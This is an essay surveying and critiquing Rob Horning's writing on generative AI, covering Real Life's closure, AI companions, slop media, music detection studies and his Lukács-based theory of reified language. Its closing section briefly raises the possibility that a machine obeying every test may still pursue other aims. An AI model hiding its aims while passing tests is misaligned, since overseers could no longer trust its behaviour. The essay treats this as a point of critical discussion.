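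Horning's last essay for the magazine, "Sneak Peeks", appeared on 2 May 2022. Real Life published nine more essays between 1 August and 1 September, all on Mondays or Thursdays, so it doesn't seem to have been winding down. The last was Zachary Loeb's "Life's a Glitch". Snap had cut about 20 percent of its staff the day before, and Jurgenson's job there also ended in 2022, according to Verso Books' *Nathan Jurgenson* page. The timing suggests a connection, but the notice now on Real Life's site gives no reason for the closure. It thanks Snap for the funding and repeats that the editors worked independently and without ads. Readers could keep getting the weekly newsletter from Horning's own Substack, without the summaries of new essays.

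## Language as a commodity: Internal exile and generative AI

Horning's newsletter, Internal exile, continues the weekly column he wrote for Real Life. The magazine announced on Twitter in September 2022 that it "no longer has funding", as Mediagazer recorded. Readers now pay for some of the criticism that Snap used to fund. Horning publishes the newsletter on Substack, where he charges for some posts and gives others away. Anyone can read the first paragraphs of a paid post, but only subscribers and people on a seven-day trial can read the rest.

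In spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Horning published an essay in Art in America that compared AI to the automatic writing of the Surrealists, who wrote without planning in the hope of surprising themselves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, offered similar surprises without the effort. According to the passage copied on Upcarta, it uses a statistical analysis of billions of words to predict which sentences should follow a prompt. Horning was unimpressed by the results, but he noticed that they had some sense a reader could "extract, or project on it". HOLO's *Rob Horning on How Automatic Writing Is the Missing Link between Surrealism* (2022) quotes this line, which makes the reader responsible for part of the meaning, a point his later essays mostly leave out.

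### Scale and the doom loop

After ChatGPT came out, Horning wrote more about who owned the models. In "Doom loopism" (2023), he argued that "AI" refers less to a technology than to a scale. Carrigan's *An accelerationist response to generative AI* quotes his reasoning that a few enormously rich firms now have enough data and computing power to run such models, which did not come from any great new invention for replacing people.

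*Toward AI Realism*, published in Spectre, a left-wing journal that shares much of Horning's politics, calls the transformer a "qualitative advance" over older AI such as Siri or facial recognition. A transformer is a neural network that weighs each word of a passage against the others. It can do much of this work in parallel, so it makes good use of thousands of chips. Horning's claim therefore needs amending to account for the transformer's design, which made it worth spending money on so much scale.

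The doom loop is the fear that generative AI will trap culture in endless copies of itself. Horning thought people overstated it, and he saw a possible benefit. A flood of generated material might expose the conflict between media companies' need for profit and the ideal of open dialogue, and force somebody to deal with it. Carrigan agrees that the fear is overstated but doesn't dismiss the decline altogether, because he thinks it sets the conditions for any political fight over the media. His caution seems right. When a reporter revealed in 2019 that YouTube had put scale and profit ahead of its users' well-being, Horning wrote in his Real Life column that the story should have surprised no one. If everybody already knows about the conflict, exposing it again is unlikely to make anyone fix it.

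### Partners who cannot reciprocate

*Reciprocal human investment* (2024), written for the Australian magazine Overland, discusses the writer Lincoln Michel's prediction that AI will write emails for other AI to summarise and answer, and that AI critics will review AI novels that nobody buys. Horning was indifferent at first, since advertisers and spammers had swamped inboxes long before and nobody was going to make him read the novels. He thought conventional advertising might even start to look handmade by comparison.

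By the end of the essay he is alarmed. He argues that communication feels real when both sides put something into it, which neither a chatbot nor the company it speaks for can do. As automated text spreads, people find it harder to tell whether the other side is making an effort, so they expect less good faith and lose the habit of making an effort themselves. He doesn't expect automation to give them more free time in return. Google had boasted in 2018 that Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in emails, saved people from typing a billion characters a week. Horning replied that automation makes the remaining work duller, citing pieceworkers who click yes or no on scraps of language to train AI.

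His indifference has held up less well than his alarm. In May 2026 Willison (2026) recommended a piece by the journalist Jason Koebler, who finds AI writing impossible to avoid and exhausting to filter. Koebler describes a "Zombie Internet", where bots mix with people who use AI and people who don't. A reader can ignore a novel by a bot more easily than a message from her sister-in-law, even if she suspects that a chatbot wrote the message.

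Horning also wrote in 2024 that the danger was not that people would find chatbots emotionally satisfying. *AI friends too cheap to meter* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. Regular use doesn't prove satisfaction, but the same essay adds that a third of the students at a talk in a Los Angeles high school said they were emotionally attached to an AI. Belshaw, in *Well, the genie is out of the bottle on AI friends*, quotes the essay's conclusion that most people use AI because they like it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Horning's picture of chatbots haranguing people from every corner.

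He seems to have changed his view. In "And you twist the darkness in your fingers", which Reletter lists among the *Internal exile* posts from the second half of 2025, he suggests that people may ask a chatbot for information as an excuse for simulated company, without the risks of real company. That explains the teenagers better than the 2024 essay did. It also doesn't undermine his main point, since people can enjoy the company of something that gives nothing back.

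### Images, videos and songs

Horning made a related argument about pictures in *Dialectic of simulation*, a paid post from June 2024. The news site 404 Media had reported that Google's image search was returning lots of generated images. Someone who wants a record of a 1930s farmhouse kitchen, for example, could look in an archive for photographs of particular kitchens, one with a cracked sink, another with a bicycle leaning on the stove. A generative model instead simulates a kitchen from what the kitchens in its training data had in common. If searchers click on this tidier picture, the search engine can rank it higher, and a later model may learn from it. Horning thinks the people who build such systems regard the simulation as an improvement because it has none of the accidents of a real kitchen.

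Image search was already full of stock photographs before generative AI, so it was never quite an archive. Many searchers only want a picture for a slide, and the generated image of a kitchen does them no harm. It could mislead a historian, but a clear label would prevent most such mistakes.

A label helps less with personal photographs, which Horning discusses in "Unwritten songs", a post that samplereality (2024) saved for a course syllabus that August. He argues that with so many cameras and editing tools, images and memories have less and less to do with each other. A woman who removes a stranger from her holiday picture knows she edited it, but ten years later she may still remember an empty beach.

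In "There are too many waterfalls here", Horning argues that the main purpose of slop videos, the cheap and often absurd clips that people make with AI, is to advertise AI companies. Chen (2025), writing in MIT Technology Review, disliked the clips at first but came to think they might be a new kind of creativity after interviewing people who make them. Both could be right, just as Kodak sold cheap cameras to sell film and some buyers took good photographs with them.

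"The songs remain the same" is about a study by the streaming company Deezer. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97 percent of people couldn't tell which was which. Someone picking the real song at random would be right a third of the time, and someone labelling each song by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. The listeners' 3 percent success rate is worse than either, so they were probably biased toward calling songs human. A person who calls 80 percent of songs human, whatever she hears, would get all three right about 3 percent of the time.

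The result is less of a problem for Horning than it might seem, because he never valued music only for its sound. He prized *Forever Changes* partly because he had to pester someone for a tape of it. In May 2019 he admitted in *Real Life* that he had basically given up on discovering new music, which no longer worked as "social currency" among the people he knew. The source of a thing can matter even to someone who can't tell it from a fake, as a mother wants a letter from her son and not a perfect forgery. But friends can share AI songs too, and those songs would then have the social value he missed.

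### The reified mind

Horning's fullest argument about AI is *The reified mind*. He probably wrote it in the second half of 2025, since it describes MIT research from that summer as "recent". He begins by setting aside what the models can do. He argues that capital has to use any technology for the same purposes, whatever its capabilities, and that in doing so capital reshapes how people work and think.

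The theory comes from Georg Lukács, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács* describes as one of the founders of Western Marxism. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács built on Marx's account of the commodity. If a coat costs $80, the price depends on arrangements between people, such as what the factory pays its machinists and how long they work. The buyer sees none of this, so the $80 looks to her like a fact about the coat, like its weight. Lukács called this appearance "phantom objectivity". Reification is the spread of this appearance, until a worker treats even his own character as a set of parts to fit into someone else's system. Horning mentions in "Petrified factuality", another 2025 post, that he had read Lukács's essay before, apparently when social media were new.

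Horning applies the theory to language. Words already turn living things into something more fixed, but they get their meanings from people dealing with one another. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence to a neighbour whose husband has died. The model can write one because many people have written to the bereaved and learned what it is kind to say. In Horning's view, the company has enclosed this shared resource, as landowners once fenced off common land, and now sells it back.

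The man buys a finished letter that seems to come from nobody in particular. Horning thinks this is the attraction, because businesses want language that works immediately, without ambiguity or a speaker whose quirks could spoil it. He compares such language to taxidermy because it looks alive but mainly reminds the reader that it is dead.

Horning also considers how generative AI affects the person who uses it to write. Lukács described how work lost more of the worker's individuality as production moved from handicraft to machine industry, and Horning expects the same of writing. Someone who never struggles over a letter loses practice at finding words for something they haven't yet worked out, and may eventually stop thinking of language as a way to do that. Horning takes this deskilling to an extreme, imagining people who no longer have desires they could put into words and an implant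 that does the wording for them.

Finally, Horning predicts a campaign against human conversation, which threatens the business of selling language because people don't have to buy words to talk to each other. The campaign would begin with sympathy for people who have relationships with chatbots and end by treating human relationships as a menace to the established order.

Horning's remark that 95 percent of businesses had found no profit boost from AI comes from the MIT research, which covered profits in 2025. The models on sale in late 2026 are far more capable, so the figure is weak evidence about businesses now. It was also an odd figure for Horning to cite, because his forecast that people will lose skills to AI depends on the percentage falling, since employers would otherwise give up on the tools.

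### New results and new meanings

Horning writes that models only enclose and commodify existing meanings and don't generate new ones. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of AI. Nobody had known whether the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was true. If "meanings" include results like this, Horning was wrong.

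He could defend a narrower claim. On his account, meaning comes from relations between people, and mathematicians settled among themselves what "prime" and "proof" mean. They will also settle the new proof's meaning as they teach it, shorten it and apply it to other problems. So AI can help produce a new result while people still make its meaning. This claim is defensible, but it no longer distinguishes models from people. A mathematician working alone also uses words that others defined, and her proof contributes nothing to the field until somebody reads it.

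*The human voice* (Sloan, 2026) gives Horning better support, because it describes AI companies' publications in a way that is very close to Horning's idea of language without a speaker. Sloan found these publications increasingly smooth and hardly ever signed, and he wondered who had written them. By contrast, he admired Alpöge's announcement because the note was so clearly human, although the work was AI-assisted.

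Language without a speaker can still be useful. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that under widely accepted theories a chatbot's output should be meaningless, since nobody intends anything by it, yet trusting it is sometimes more rational than trusting a person. He answers that users engage with it as a kind of fiction. The man with the letter could go further and adopt the words as his own. If he reads it, changes a line about his neighbour's garden and signs it, she does have a letter from someone who meant it.

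Masley suggests, with little confidence, that chatbots disturb people because the information they give doesn't come from a person of high or low status. That would be a relief to a student afraid of asking a stupid question. Horning wrote in 2011 that people who prescribe difficulty to others are protecting their own status, and a professional writer who defends the craft of writing could be suspected of doing the same.

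Underwood, a literary scholar, sees models as continuing a long process in which language let people coordinate and pass on what they knew, and writing made those patterns more durable. Heckman (2026), in *AI*, likewise connects AI to earlier writing technologies and expects it to open new literary possibilities. If they are right, culture grows by moving words out of people's heads and into things. Horning can answer that a company owns its model and sets the terms of use, whereas nobody owns English. Ownership is the strongest part of his case, though it applies much less to models that anyone can download and run.

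Horning has looked to art for something that models can't generate. Belshaw's *Serious art, influencers, and AI* quotes at length from "Empire of the senseless", in which Horning draws on the philosopher J. M. Bernstein to argue that serious art keeps open a gap between what exists and what anyone can describe or "predictively" generate. On this view, a machine can completely determine whatever people can completely describe, so a work that critics never exhaust is evidence of freedom. Belshaw wanted him to consider studies suggesting that an artist's reputation depends just as much on social connections. If critics keep finding new meanings in a painting partly because the right people championed it, they might also keep finding them in a generated picture with the right champions.

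### Deskilling and conversation

Horning cites no study comparing people's writing before and after they started using a chatbot. Kinzel (2026), in *Reification, Abstraction, Idealism*, recounts that critics have often accused Lukács of idealism, roughly the mistake of explaining society by its forms of thought. A similar complaint fits Horning, who infers what happens in people's heads from the form of the product they buy. Researchers could test for deskilling, though, by having one group write its letters with a chatbot for a year and another without, then asking both to write one unaided.

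In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist describes the opposite of what Horning predicts. The novelist got ChatGPT to write pieces such as a history of the Beatles as extortionists under a psychopathic Ringo. The results were funny, though not good, and the novelist concluded that such programs could add voice and idiosyncrasy to prose. But the novelist already knew how to write, and Horning's worry applies more to a fourteen-year-old who has never written a page without help.

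Horning's forecast of a campaign against conversation looks weaker, because he writes as if the whole established order shared the chatbot companies' interests. The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* reports that the Chinese government, worried about falling birth rates, has banned AI companies from having "design goals of replacing social interaction". A state that wants more children has a reason to protect human relationships, and so do employers who will need workers in twenty years.

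His contrast between living conversation and dead machine text is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 defence of bots, in which he said that much human conversation is recited small talk. On that view, people used ready-made language long before companies sold it by subscription, and chatbots have made doing so easier.

### Controlling the machines

These essays hardly touch on AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2019 Horning treated OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 as publicity, and in *The reified mind* he moves quickly past the critics who study system cards, the documents in which developers report on a model's abilities and risks. He came closest in a short note introducing his Real Life package on bots in December 2016. Horning (2016) observed that people can change a bot's code and training data, give it orders and measure how well it complies,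 but can't look into its mind, any more than they can look into each other's. He predicted that people would insist on bots as self-centred as economists believe humans to be, because they would find any other kind impossible to control.

The observation describes a real difficulty, since a machine that obeys in every test may still have other aims. The prediction reads more like a joke about economists. As a method of control it would be dangerous, because a self-interested machine obeys only while obeying benefits it. But the note includes a possibility missing from the later essays, that owners may be unable to make the technology do what they want. Horning assumes they can when he says that capital always uses technology for the same purposes.
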